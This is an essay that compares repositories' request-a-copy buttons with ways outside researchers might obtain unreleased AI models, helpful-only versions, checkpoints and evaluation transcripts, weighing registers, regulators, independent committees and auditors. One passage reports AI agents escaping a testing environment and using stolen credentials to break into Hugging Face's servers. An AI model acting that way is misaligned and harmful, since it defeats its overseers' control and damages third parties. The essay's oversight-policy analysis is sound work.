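# Request-a-copy access as a template for outside research on restricted AI models and evaluation data

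## How the request-a-copy button works, and what AI companies restrict

A request-a-copy button is a feature of institutional repositories, the online archives where universities keep their researchers' papers. Some of those papers are under embargo, meaning the publisher forbids open posting for a period, often six to twelve months. A reader can press the button to request an embargoed paper. The software forwards the request to the author, who sends a copy, declines, or does nothing. Repositories have offered the feature since 2006.

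AI companies also hold material that outside researchers want but the companies will not publish, such as unreleased models, versions without the usual safeguards, and records of safety tests. Each company largely decides for itself who gets access and how much. The request-a-copy button has a long record of similar decisions, in which the person who has the item considers one request at a time. That makes it a natural place to look for a template, though its usefulness depends on the details of both cases.

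### From reprint cards to a button

Researchers were asking authors for copies of papers long before the button existed. Publishers used to supply authors with reprints, bulk copies of a single article for teaching or research, and a scientist without a subscription to the journal would write to the author for one. Becker Medical Library's *Obtaining an Article Before the Internet* describes this as a professional courtesy, widespread by the 1920s, and shows some of the request cards. One was sent to a Dr. Edmund Cowdry for a 1940 paper. Another, from 1972, came with a printed label for the author to stick on the return envelope. Universities had postcards preprinted with a request, and according to Google Scholar (2015), the sender would mail one and hope for a response in six to ten weeks.

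The fullest account of how the reprint-request card became a button is *Open Access Mandates and the 'Fair Dealing' Button* (Sale, Couture and colleagues, 2010). Two of its five authors built the button, so it is not a neutral history. By their account, journal publishers openly or tacitly accepted the exchange of reprints, even when an author ran out and mailed a photocopy. From the early 1980s, authors began to answer the cards by email. Repositories later let an author post a paper once for everybody, but 37% of journals did not endorse immediate open posting.

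Leslie Carr of the University of Southampton wrote the button for EPrints, a widely used repository program, in 2006. Eloy Rodrigues of the University of Minho in Portugal then reproduced it for a second program, DSpace. Minho's documentation for the DSpace add-on credits Stevan Harnad, a leading advocate of open access, with the suggestion.

The immediate aim was to get more papers into repositories. Hitchcock (2006), in *Boost repository content with EPrints "Request eprint" button*, estimated that repositories were capturing about 15% of eligible material. With the button, a wary author could deposit a paper, keep it closed and still respond to requests for it. Hitchcock hoped that authors who saw the demand would then open the file to everyone. The button also made it easier for universities to require authors to deposit every accepted paper, whether or not it was open.

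### One request, step by step

Readers can request a paper when the repository lists it but locks the file. Everyone can see the title, authors and journal, so readers know the paper exists and can ask for it by name. Cambridge marks locked files with a padlock icon.

Clicking the button or the locked file opens a form that asks for an email address and a purpose. In the Canadian repository that Sale and colleagues use as their example, the purpose is fixed text. It states in general terms the conditions under which copyright law allows copying for research and similar uses, and the reader agrees with a second click. The current DSpace manual instead describes a free-text box for the reason. The University of Cambridge advises readers to say who they are, what they work on and why they want that particular item, and gives a sample message from an imaginary linguist who wants to consult a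 thesis for its methodology. It also warns that readers may not do this, so authors may have to decide with little information. There is little sign that anyone checks what readers write. The only checks on requesters that the DSpace manual mentions are a setting that limits requests to registered users and an optional captcha.

The software then emails whoever deposited the paper, so the reader never needs to see the author's address. The sample email that Sale and colleagues print lists the requester's address, the paper and the purpose of the request, and has links for sending the file or rejecting the request. The sample also includes a note that accepting many requests for the same document in a short period may infringe copyright.

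Cambridge's service first ran into trouble when it looked up who had deposited an item. According to University of Cambridge's *Request a copy* (2016), library staff rather than authors had deposited most of the items, so the emails went to library staff, including some who had left the university. Tracing the right author could bring the time spent on a single request to 30 minutes. The library moved people from their usual jobs to handle the work, and began to collect authors' addresses at the time of deposit.

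An author who approves a request has little else to do, because the software attaches the file. EPrints originally let the author send the paper, refuse the request, or open the paper to everyone immediately. DSpace has a version of the third option, a box the author can tick to ask the repository's administrator to lift the restriction. Since version 9.0, DSpace can also send a link instead of an attachment, which it does by default for files larger than about 20 megabytes. A repository can let the author choose when the link expires. After that, the reader can no longer download the file but keeps any copy already saved.

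The author may also not reply. Cambridge tells readers that a response can take days or weeks and may never come. *Summary of request process/emails*, from the thesis repository White Rose eTheses Online, similarly warns that access is at the author's discretion and that staff cannot release a restricted thesis without the author's permission. DSpace has a setting for silent rejection, under which a reader cannot tell a refusal from an overlooked email. At the three universities whose figures Sale and colleagues report, between 37% and 72% of requests got no reply.

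### Who holds what

The reader who requests a paper has a use for it but no right to demand it. The author has the final draft and decides whether to share it. The publisher holds the copyright or an exclusive licence, so it can forbid open posting, but it takes no part in individual requests and normally never hears of them. The repository stores the file but acts only as a go-between. Cambridge says that the library may not share an embargoed work, although the author may.

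The button's promoters differ in tone on why an author may legally send a copy. Hitchcock's announcement said there were no implications for copyright. Sale and colleagues concede that publishers' policies normally imply that even a single copy needs permission. They base the author's freedom to send one on fair dealing in Commonwealth countries and fair use in the United States, exceptions in copyright law that allow some copying without the owner's consent.

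The author decides whether to grant the request, even though the publisher imposed the restriction. Most authors want readers and lose nothing by sending a copy. The publisher might lose something but has no say in the decision.

### What outsiders want from an AI developer

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its most closely guarded part is its weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. Many developers therefore keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send inputs to the model and receive its outputs.

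Ordinary use of this kind is widely available. In *Broadening access to AI for scientists* (November 2026), OpenAI promises up to 200,000 researchers free access to ChatGPT, a product it already sells to subscribers. People who study the safety of these systems often need other kinds of access, which Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe in detail in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

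One thing AI companies restrict is early access to unreleased models. Testers who get only the commercial product cannot find a danger before the public is exposed to it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release, so that a test of the finished version comes too late. The possibility of such early risks is also a reason to want checkpoints, versions of a model saved at different points in its training, because a researcher can use a series of them to see when a behaviour first appeared.

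Testers may also ask for a version with fewer safeguards. When a model refuses to explain how to culture a dangerous virus, testers cannot tell from the refusal whether it could have. Developers therefore make "helpful-only" models, which answer any request, including harmful ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how subject experts tested such a model with their own biological scenarios before the company released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. But Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model for a cyberattack.

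AI companies also restrict access to a model's internals. With black-box access, a researcher sees only the model's inputs and outputs, sometimes including the written reasoning (the "chain of thought") that it produces on the way to an answer. White-box access extends to activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes as it handles an input, and gradients, which indicate how training would adjust the weights. It also lets researchers retrain the model toward a goal they choose. Grey-box access lies between the two. Deeper access is useful because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so black-box results depend heavily on their skill at prompting. Methods that work on the internals have also uncovered behaviour that prompting missed entirely. The argument against deeper access is that the internals reveal trade secrets. Even the probabilities that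 a model assigns to possible next words can allow an analyst to work out details of its size and design. However, researchers can do white-box work without receiving the weights, either through a special API or on the developer's premises.

The last group is evaluation data, meaning the test items, scoring rules, transcripts and results that a developer uses to assess a model. A transcript is the full record of the model's inputs, outputs and actions in one test or session. Companies can disclose very little of this. OpenAI came close to the minimum when it gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Charnock and colleagues place full internal reports at the other end of the range, along with transcripts of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. An outsider could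 use these to judge whether a low score on a dangerous skill reflected a real limit or too little effort in testing. But transcripts can contain hazardous detail, such as information about specific pathogens, and once test items enter training data, later scores on them mean little.

### Lending the tool and keeping the file

Controlled access of this sort is usually called structured access. The term and the first full statement of the idea come from Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*. The developer lets people use a model through a channel that limits what they can do, and withholds whatever they would need to escape those limits by copying or modifying the model. Shevlane's argument is that software, such as a file of weights, is both information that people can inspect and pass on and a tool that they can use on the right computer. Shevlane proposes lending the tool without giving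 away the information, and compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

Shevlane objects to sharing the file itself, even with a chosen few, because the giver cannot take it back if it later proves harmful and the recipients can pass it on. Holding back part of it doesn't help much either. Microsoft researchers worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT, so they released the model without the final piece of code needed to produce text. Users either could do nothing with it or found a substitute for the missing code online, which gave them the complete model.

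Restricting access to a model doesn't rule out close study of it. Shevlane suggests that a researcher could upload an analysis program, which the developer would run on the model before returning the results. In a later summary, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane proposed that developers offer researchers checkpoints, and special logins that give deeper access than paying customers have. Bucknall and Trager took up the idea in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023) and asked researchers what they needed. Some had dropped lines of work because they couldn't get access to a suitable model.

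A successful request through the button ends with a file in the reader's inbox, which is the outcome structured access is meant to prevent.

### Requests to AI companies today

Request-a-copy and AI companies' access arrangements are more alike in who decides. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside access to frontier systems still depends on the developer's discretion and often stops at a black-box API. Some developers have given chosen organisations much more. OpenAI has given outside testers early checkpoints, models with fewer safeguards and chains of thought, under confidentiality agreements and with OpenAI entitled to review what the testers publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company supplied its most capable internal models and non-public information, then approved what METR could disclose.

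The newest arrangement embeds outside researchers in the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first participants. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms for Transluce, a non-profit research lab. Its staff get six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, as well as selected alignment evaluations and a large number of transcripts. They can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report publicly what it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined.

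That clause about asking for more has the same form as a request-a-copy button, in that an outsider names an item and the holder says yes or no. The resemblance seems accidental. None of the proposals and pilots described here is modelled on the button, so any lesson from it has to come from comparing its record with theirs.

An AI developer is both author and publisher. It has the model or data, usually owns the rights, and stands to lose if something leaks. The copyright exception helps an author share a paper when the publisher objects, but it doesn't entitle a reader to a copy if the author refuses. A developer can show outsiders its own model without any exception, if it is willing to. An outside tester is closer to the author's position. Contract terms that OpenAI published in 2025 treat the outputs of its unreleased models as its confidential information, so a tester can have the transcripts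 and still need the company's written approval to publish them. Can case-by-case discretion, backed by a legal exception, do for models and evaluation data what it does for papers?

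## Recording what exists before deciding who may see it

A reader can use the request-a-copy button only if someone has already deposited the paper in the repository and recorded its title. Few authors did this unprompted, so universities and research funders adopted mandates requiring researchers to deposit what they write. The first mandates treated depositing a paper and opening it to the public as a single act, so a publisher that forbade open posting also delayed the deposit. The button made it practical to separate deposit from public access.

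### One paper under three mandates

Suppose a journal accepts a paper in March and its publisher forbids open posting for a year. Under a delayed-deposit mandate, the author may wait until the embargo ends before depositing anything. Until then the repository may have neither a file nor a listing, leaving readers nothing to request. Under opt-out mandates, such as Harvard's, authors are supposed to negotiate with the publisher for the right to post. Publishers can refuse, and some authors would rather not ask, so these mandates have to offer waivers, and a paper with a waiver may never be deposited.

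Under an immediate-deposit mandate, the author deposits the final draft in March, whatever the publisher's terms. The university then has a copy, although the publisher still has a say over when the file opens. Even if the file is closed, the listing is public and readers can use the button to request a copy from that day. If the author enters the date the embargo ends, the software opens the file automatically. Sale and colleagues favour acceptance as the deadline for deposit because it is a natural milestone in an author's work.

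Sale and colleagues claim that the button's main effect was to make such mandates possible. Depositing a closed article looks like a pointless chore if nobody can read it, and the button gives the deposit a use. Only 551 of 7,864 articles at Southampton (7%) and 353 of 7,515 at Minho (5%) were closed. They argue that without the button, all the open articles might be missing from the repositories too.

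That is very uncertain, because the Southampton count goes back to 2001, five years before the button existed, and isn't compared with one from a university that had a mandate but no button. The closed share also doesn't have to stay small. By 2015, about 6,700 of Minho's 32,600 items were closed, roughly a fifth, though that count includes theses and other items as well as articles.

Those later figures come from *Open Access and the Request Eprint Button*, the journalist Poynder's (2015) interview with Eloy Rodrigues, who built the DSpace version of the button. Poynder had assumed that the button was only meant to get embargoed papers to readers, and wondered what the point of it was if it mainly encouraged mandates. Rodrigues replied that it had both purposes. In a later essay, Poynder asked whether the end justified "the sleight of hand involved in using the Button" to promote mandates.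 Stevan Harnad answered in the comments that there was only "sluggishness of hand", on the part of some authors and most institutions. Harnad cares much less about how often authors grant requests than about whether every article is deposited at acceptance, and he expects the rest to follow sooner or later once that happens.

One of the button paper's co-authors, who had spent a year persuading colleagues to deposit their work, offered some support in the same discussion. The co-author had found the button essential for calming colleagues' fear of infringing copyright, and advised depositing everything and choosing closed access when in doubt. This is one person's testimony, but it shows how the button could increase deposits even if few readers use it.

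Harnad's confidence is reasonable for papers, because authors want readers and most embargoes expire. An AI developer has no embargo that must expire, so it could list every model and refuse every request indefinitely. This makes Poynder's doubt more serious for AI than it was for papers.

### What AI companies have to disclose

For an AI company, the equivalent of a repository's listings would be a public register of the models it uses internally, the checkpoints it has kept, the evaluations it has run and the transcripts it has stored. An entry would show that an item exists without promising anyone access to it. Current disclosure rules provide parts of such a register, mostly for models already on sale.

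One such rule is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025). It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. When they deploy a new model, they must publish a transparency report that gives the model's release date, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card, the document in which many companies describe a new model's testing and risks, can serve as the report.

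The duty to publish under SB 53 begins when a company deploys a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. Sharing it mainly for evaluation doesn't count. A company can therefore use a model internally for months, and let outside testers see it, without publishing anything about it. SB 53 works much like a delayed-deposit mandate, since the public record is due only when the model is released.

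State officials learn more than the public does. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes a secure portal for submitting the summaries. They are exempt from the state's public records law, and only staff with a specific need to know may read them. Even those staff may not get a complete inventory of models, because the summaries need not include a model that nobody has assessed.

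The European Union has a voluntary code for general-purpose AI (GPAI) that sets out how companies can comply with the AI Act. Signatories to its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), agree to keep detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and to give them to the EU's AI Office on request. The Code's definition of a model generally includes the most advanced versions with few or no safeguards, so the records could cover a helpful-only version. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules, including by requesting information, on 2 August 2026.

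The public gets much less from the Code. Companies must publish summaries only if and as far as they are needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information. The Code comes closer to immediate deposit than anything in SB 53, but only the regulator can find out which records exist.

Companies sometimes volunteer more in their system cards. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, collects what OpenAI disclosed about o3, a model it released in 2025. OpenAI published results for a helpful-only version beside those for the launch version, so outsiders know that this version existed. It also wrote that it had tested intermediate checkpoints throughout training, but outsiders can't tell from this how many it kept. OpenAI named several organisations that had early access, but the Stanford team gave it no point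 for disclosing specialised access because it was unclear whether other organisations had it too.

That assessment was part of a wider comparison in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14. The fall is an imperfect measure of growing secrecy because 55 of the indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and the team had made several of the others stricter. But some companies had also stopped disclosing things they used to disclose. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit their own reports, down from 74% the year before.

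The Index shows that a published evaluation can reveal little about the underlying data. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies published capability test results, but only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. None disclosed how far the test items overlapped with the model's training data. Only four published risk evaluations when they released the model.

The Index also covers only one released flagship model per company. None of its 100 indicators requires a list of internal models, stored checkpoints or transcripts, so a company could score full marks without outside researchers knowing what else there is to request.

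### What an entry could contain

A register entry need not reveal much. For an imaginary unreleased model, it might read as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Model 2026-14 |
| Description | General-purpose model; accepts text and images |
| Status | Unreleased; in internal use for coding and research since 7 September 2026 |
| Versions kept | Current version; one helpful-only version; 18 training checkpoints, kept until September 2028 |
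| Evaluations run | Three on cyberattacks, two on biology, one on sabotage of safety research; August to October 2026 |
| Transcripts stored | About 40,000, from all six evaluations; kept until October 2028 |
| Outside access so far | One non-profit; one government institute |
| Access status | Model and checkpoints: on request, on company premises. Cyberattack and sabotage transcripts: on request. Biology transcripts: closed |
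| Withheld from this entry | Model size and training method (trade secrets); names of the biology tests (public safety) |
| Next review of closed items | 1 March 2027 |
| Requests to | External research access desk |

Several of these fields have precedents. In Stanford CRFM's sample answers for companies, a developer states how many academics, non-profits and government bodies have special access. The "withheld" line follows SB 53, which requires a company that redacts a published document to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy permit, and to keep the unredacted information for five years. The review date is a weak substitute for the end of an embargo, since it commits the company only to another review. Requests go to a desk rather than a named employee because Cambridge's requests went astray when the person on record had left.

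Setting a deadline for each entry is harder. A repository can work from the date of a journal's acceptance letter, which comes from outside the university, but training an AI model produces many checkpoints and no such letter. SB 53 already requires large developers to publish how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". A register could require an entry at that decision and list the checkpoints as a group, so the company wouldn't have to file a notice for each one.

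### Models that outsiders don't know about

An outsider cannot ask for an internal model by name if the model has no entry. In its pilot with OpenAI, for example, Transluce will report which of its requests OpenAI declined, but it won't know to request a model it has never heard of, so that model won't appear among the refusals. OpenAI could grant every request and still have many models outsiders don't know about.

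Where no register exists, the best approach may be for an outsider to ask for a model by description instead, such as the most capable model now in internal use. But the company still decides which model fits, and the outsider has no list to check that choice against.

A register could have the same weakness if companies left things out. Even universities struggle to show that their repositories are complete. Harnad proposed comparing deposits with the articles listed in commercial indexes such as Web of Science. Poynder objected that these indexes miss some work and that universities don't know everything their researchers publish. No outside index exists for internal AI models. An auditor or someone else with access to the company's systems would have to check the register, or employees would have to report omissions.

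Companies and governments also have reasons to keep the existence of such models secret. A paper's title becomes public when the journal publishes it, and the publisher wants people to see it, so the immediate-deposit mandate never had to overcome an interest in hiding a paper's existence. But competitors could learn from a register of AI models and evaluation data how far a company has got and what it is working on, and thieves could learn that it holds a version without safeguards. When the California Legislature exempted internal-risk summaries from public records requests, it reasoned that they might contain information that "could threaten public safety". A badly designed register might also lead companies to keep less, because they would have a reason to delete transcripts if each one created an entry and then a stream of requests.

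These arguments are better reasons for withholding details than for withholding the whole list. Nine of the 13 companies in the Index already publish some kind of roadmap of coming models, features or products, so they don't treat every unreleased model as a secret. Eight describe how they protect their weights from theft. Wan and colleagues argue that disclosure at that level reduces security little, if at all, and note that Anthropic and Google provide it even though they cite security as a reason for not disclosing other information. Unlike a register, though, a roadmap lists only what the company chooses to include.

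A company could file the full register with a regulator or auditor and publish a shorter version, applying SB 53's redaction rule to internal models as well as released ones. In the most sensitive cases, the company might state in the public entry only that it uses one more model internally and is withholding the details for cybersecurity reasons. A researcher couldn't tell from that whether the model was worth studying, but could at least ask about it and record the answer.

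## Choosing who decides on a request

Once a researcher can name a model or a set of transcripts, someone has to decide whether to share it. With the request-a-copy button, the author decides, and usually has good reason to agree. If the author refuses, perhaps because the request comes from a rival, the harm is limited because the published version is still in the journal.

An AI developer has a conflict of interest that most authors don't. It may learn something useful from outside research, but the research may also show that its safeguards fail or that its own test results were too optimistic. The company therefore has the most reason to turn away the researcher with the most damaging question. This can happen without bad faith, because a company can sincerely believe that its critics are careless. If nobody else has the model, a researcher who is refused has no other way to get access.

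### Why an employee can't take the author's place

An AI company could imitate the button by sending each request to the employee who knows the item best, such as the engineer who ran an evaluation. But a paper's author doesn't work for the publisher that restricts the paper, whereas the engineer works for the AI company, which owns the material and can dismiss anyone who shares it without permission. A dispute at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 shows how vulnerable such an employee would be.

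In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, which published a detailed report in late August. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical point of contact. The other two were Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the break-in, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

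The two sides disagree about the reason for the dismissals. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's original report that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI's statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, accused them of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or the break-in. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) also quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

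Korbak says that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang's account doesn't involve METR. She says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She says it had given her that access for recruiting and that she had asked the IT department to remove it. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Their joint letter says that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

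Outsiders can't tell whose account is right without the evidence behind OpenAI's accusations, but both accounts give reasons not to leave decisions to an employee. If OpenAI is right, well-informed staff broke the rules on what they could share. If Korbak is right, an employee whose job was to talk to an outside evaluator lost that job over how he did it. Either way, an employee who receives a request would be wise to refuse it or pass it to a manager, which in effect leaves the decision with the company.

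The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors less access. So far OpenAI has kept working with METR, which it named in November as a participant in its embedded assessments.

### Leaving it to the developer

Most of the researcher programmes that AI companies advertise offer a discount on something researchers could already buy. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program* gives successful applicants up to $1,000 in credits to spend on the company's publicly available models. The credits expire after a year. OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December, and its usage policies apply even to safety research. The *Researcher Access Program FAQ* directs researchers whose accounts are suspended to appeal through OpenAI's help centre, so OpenAI hears appeals against its own decisions.

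Companies can also shape the research by choosing which fields are eligible. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* lists seven, all in the natural sciences, mathematics, engineering or computing. A psychologist who studies how chatbots affect users would fall outside the list. Meeting the criteria does not guarantee approval.

Anthropic's programme is closer to safety research. According to *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, Anthropic offers free credits for work on safety and alignment topics "that we consider high priority". In a May 2025 version of the page, Anthropic described the programme as high-volume and said it could not extend to non-public or experimental models. Under the rules of a separate programme for scientists, Anthropic chooses recipients "in its sole discretion".

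Published routes to models with fewer safeguards depend on the applicant's field. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 describes them as two versions of the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A researcher who studies deception in AI models may work in neither field.

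Researchers discussed this gap in the comments on *Model access for third-parties*, a mid-2026 essay. One commenter knew of application routes for cybersecurity work at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but of none for removing the safeguards that restrict research on AI itself. Another wrote that Apollo Research did not have access to a version of the then-current Fable model without those restrictions. By contrast, METR has said publicly that OpenAI gave it a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without such safeguards for a pre-release evaluation.

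Some access used to be much less formal. One participant recalled that OpenAI had quite liberally shared the base version of GPT-4, which lacks the later training that makes a model a helpful assistant. Outsiders, the participant said, could have got it by sending a Slack message. That may be the closest an AI company has come to a request-a-copy button, though it would only have worked for people who knew whom to message.

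A developer has good reasons to want the final decision on requests. It will take much of the blame if a helpful-only model leaks, and every extra login is another that could be stolen. Some commenters thought evaluators might reasonably not disclose that they have special access, because hackers and spies would want their credentials.

Staff time is another constraint. Requests took up librarians' time at Cambridge, but an AI company may need engineers to set up a secure environment, lawyers to agree terms and specialists to read thousands of transcripts for hazardous detail. If it had to do this for everyone who asked, it would have less time for the applicants with the best plans.

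The developer also knows things that an outside committee wouldn't. An ordinary-looking transcript might reveal a weakness the company hasn't fixed, and the company may be unable to explain the problem to the applicant without revealing the weakness. Similar concerns appear in the principles OpenAI published for outside assessors in September 2026, which include time for the company to fix what assessors find before publication, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

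These are reasons to let the developer object to a request and, in a few cases, block it, but they don't justify letting it choose between equally careful researchers based on what they want to study. Companies can also disclose secrets when it suits them. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that they routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems.

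### Giving outsiders what employees have

*Model access for third-parties* proposes a simpler rule, "model access parity", under which chosen outsiders would get roughly the same models as the company's own staff. It focuses mainly on using the models to speed up research, and argues that even a short delay in access could leave outsiders far behind if AI progress keeps accelerating.

The essay illustrates this with figures from a forecast of how much AI will speed up software research. In the forecast for February 2029, the newest internal models speed it up 84-fold, and models three months older speed it up 9-fold. By May 2029 the figures are 1,700 and 84. With the same three-month delay, outsiders' speedup is therefore about 9 times smaller in February and about 20 times smaller in May. The essay's author expects these numbers to exaggerate the gap, because much of what outsiders do will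 benefit less from AI than software research does. The numbers also depend entirely on the forecast being right.

A commenter argued that researchers who study AI need to be able to retrain models and inspect their internals, and that this is about as important as access for speeding up work. In response to the security objection, the commenter said that companies will increasingly want systems that stay safe even if an attacker gets an employee's login. If companies build such systems, a much smaller group of outsiders could use them without adding much risk.

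*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with employee-level access, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised the same on 12 September 2026. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's November pilot but thinks it falls short of that promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise describes the pilot as much more restrictive.

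Parity would take away much of the company's power to refuse awkward requests one at a time, but it would make the choice of people matter more. The essay's list of possible outsiders includes METR, academic laboratories, grantmakers and builders of cyber-defences, and the author accepts that three to five organisations might provide most of the benefit. If the company picks those few, it can still avoid its critics through that single choice.

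### An independent committee

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, recommend that an independent body sort AI systems into levels of access. In their view, developers are quick but nobody checks their work, and regulators have authority but are slow and imprecise. Their proposal concerns classes of systems more than individual requests, but medicine has an independent body that decides on individual requests.

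The Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project handles requests for data from clinical trials. The companies that ran the trials are in a position much like an AI developer's. They hold the data, and a new analysis might show that a profitable drug works less well than they had said. Johnson & Johnson nevertheless agreed in 2014 to let Yale decide on requests for data from its drug trials.

Applicants to YODA submit a research question and an analysis plan, and declare their funding and conflicts of interest. The reviewers consider whether the purpose is scientific and whether the data could answer the question. They reject requests meant for a lawsuit or for commercial gain. The company can point out practical obstacles, such as the risk of identifying patients, but it doesn't judge the research's merit. Successful applicants sign an agreement and normally analyse the data on a secure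 platform.

YODA has approved the large majority of the requests it has decided. That is encouraging, but the high approval rate could partly reflect who applies, since a detailed application form discourages people with weak plans. Johnson & Johnson has helped pay for the project, so Yale's independence depends on the terms of their agreement and on working in public view.

Judging danger is the harder problem for AI. Releasing trial data can compromise patients' privacy, but reviewers have well-tested ways to limit that risk. A committee deciding on a request for a helpful-only model would have to judge whether the applicant could use it for a cyberattack or lose it to someone who would. The committee would need security specialists and probably some confidential briefings from the developer. Evaluation transcripts with the hazardous parts removed are closer to what YODA handles, and would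 be a sensible place to start.

### A public authority

A committee like YODA works only if the company agrees to it. Under Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, regulators can require very large online platforms and search engines to give data to researchers the regulators have vetted. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health, or how well the platforms deal with those risks.

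A researcher applies to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the decision. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work. They must also show that they need the requested data and can protect it, and promise to publish their results free of charge.

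If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data, or that access would create significant weaknesses in its security or in the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also suggest another way to meet the researcher's need. The coordinator then decides whether to change the request. So the platform can raise most of the concerns that an AI developer would have, but it has to give reasons, and the coordinator weighs them.

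The route for non-public data opened on 29 October 2025, so its record is still short, but enforcement of a related duty gives some idea of how platforms may respond. Article 40 also requires platforms to let researchers study data that is already public on their services. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this access too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including one concerning researchers' access to public data. If large companies resist sharing even public posts, a law on unreleased AI models would need deadlines and penalties from the start.

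A public authority also has conflicts of interest. A government may want to keep a powerful model from foreign researchers, or may use the model itself and prefer that nobody study that use. A regulator that can require a company to give access to its models can usually also forbid it. Commenters on *Model access for third-parties* thought outside access to unreleased models might already need the US government's approval.

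### A standing auditor

Each of these arrangements depends on a researcher making a request. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and many co-authors, instead proposes that an independent auditor have continuing access to a company's non-public information and check its safety and security claims. The auditor could examine models in internal use as well as released ones, read records of how the company makes decisions, and interview staff. This partly solves the problem of models that outsiders don't know about, because the auditor could start looking without knowing a model's name.

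The proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence an audit can support. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out any deception large enough to matter. The first level matches the best current practice, and the authors recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. They want the leading companies to reach the second soon, which would give auditors more access and make them less dependent on the company's statements. The top two aren't yet feasible, so nobody knows how well they would work.

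A company that picks and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. Developers can also now heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, according to the proposal. It would therefore standardise the terms of audits, make auditors disclose their financial ties and require a waiting period before people move between auditing and the industry. It also calls for new ways to pay for audits and for a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the accounting firms that audit US listed companies.

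An auditor would still be a poor substitute for outside researchers. Audits mostly check a company against its own claims, the law and good industry practice, while a researcher might ask something that no standard covers yet. But an auditor who already has access could help assess other people's requests. If a developer said a set of transcripts was too dangerous to share, the auditor could read a sample and tell a committee whether that was true.

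One option is to give the developer a fixed time to object to a request on grounds of security, other people's confidential information or unreasonable cost. An auditor would check the facts behind the objection, and an independent committee would decide. For routine items, the committee could approve a whole class in advance and leave the company's access desk to check that each applicant qualifies. Otherwise, decisions could easily take longer than the research itself.

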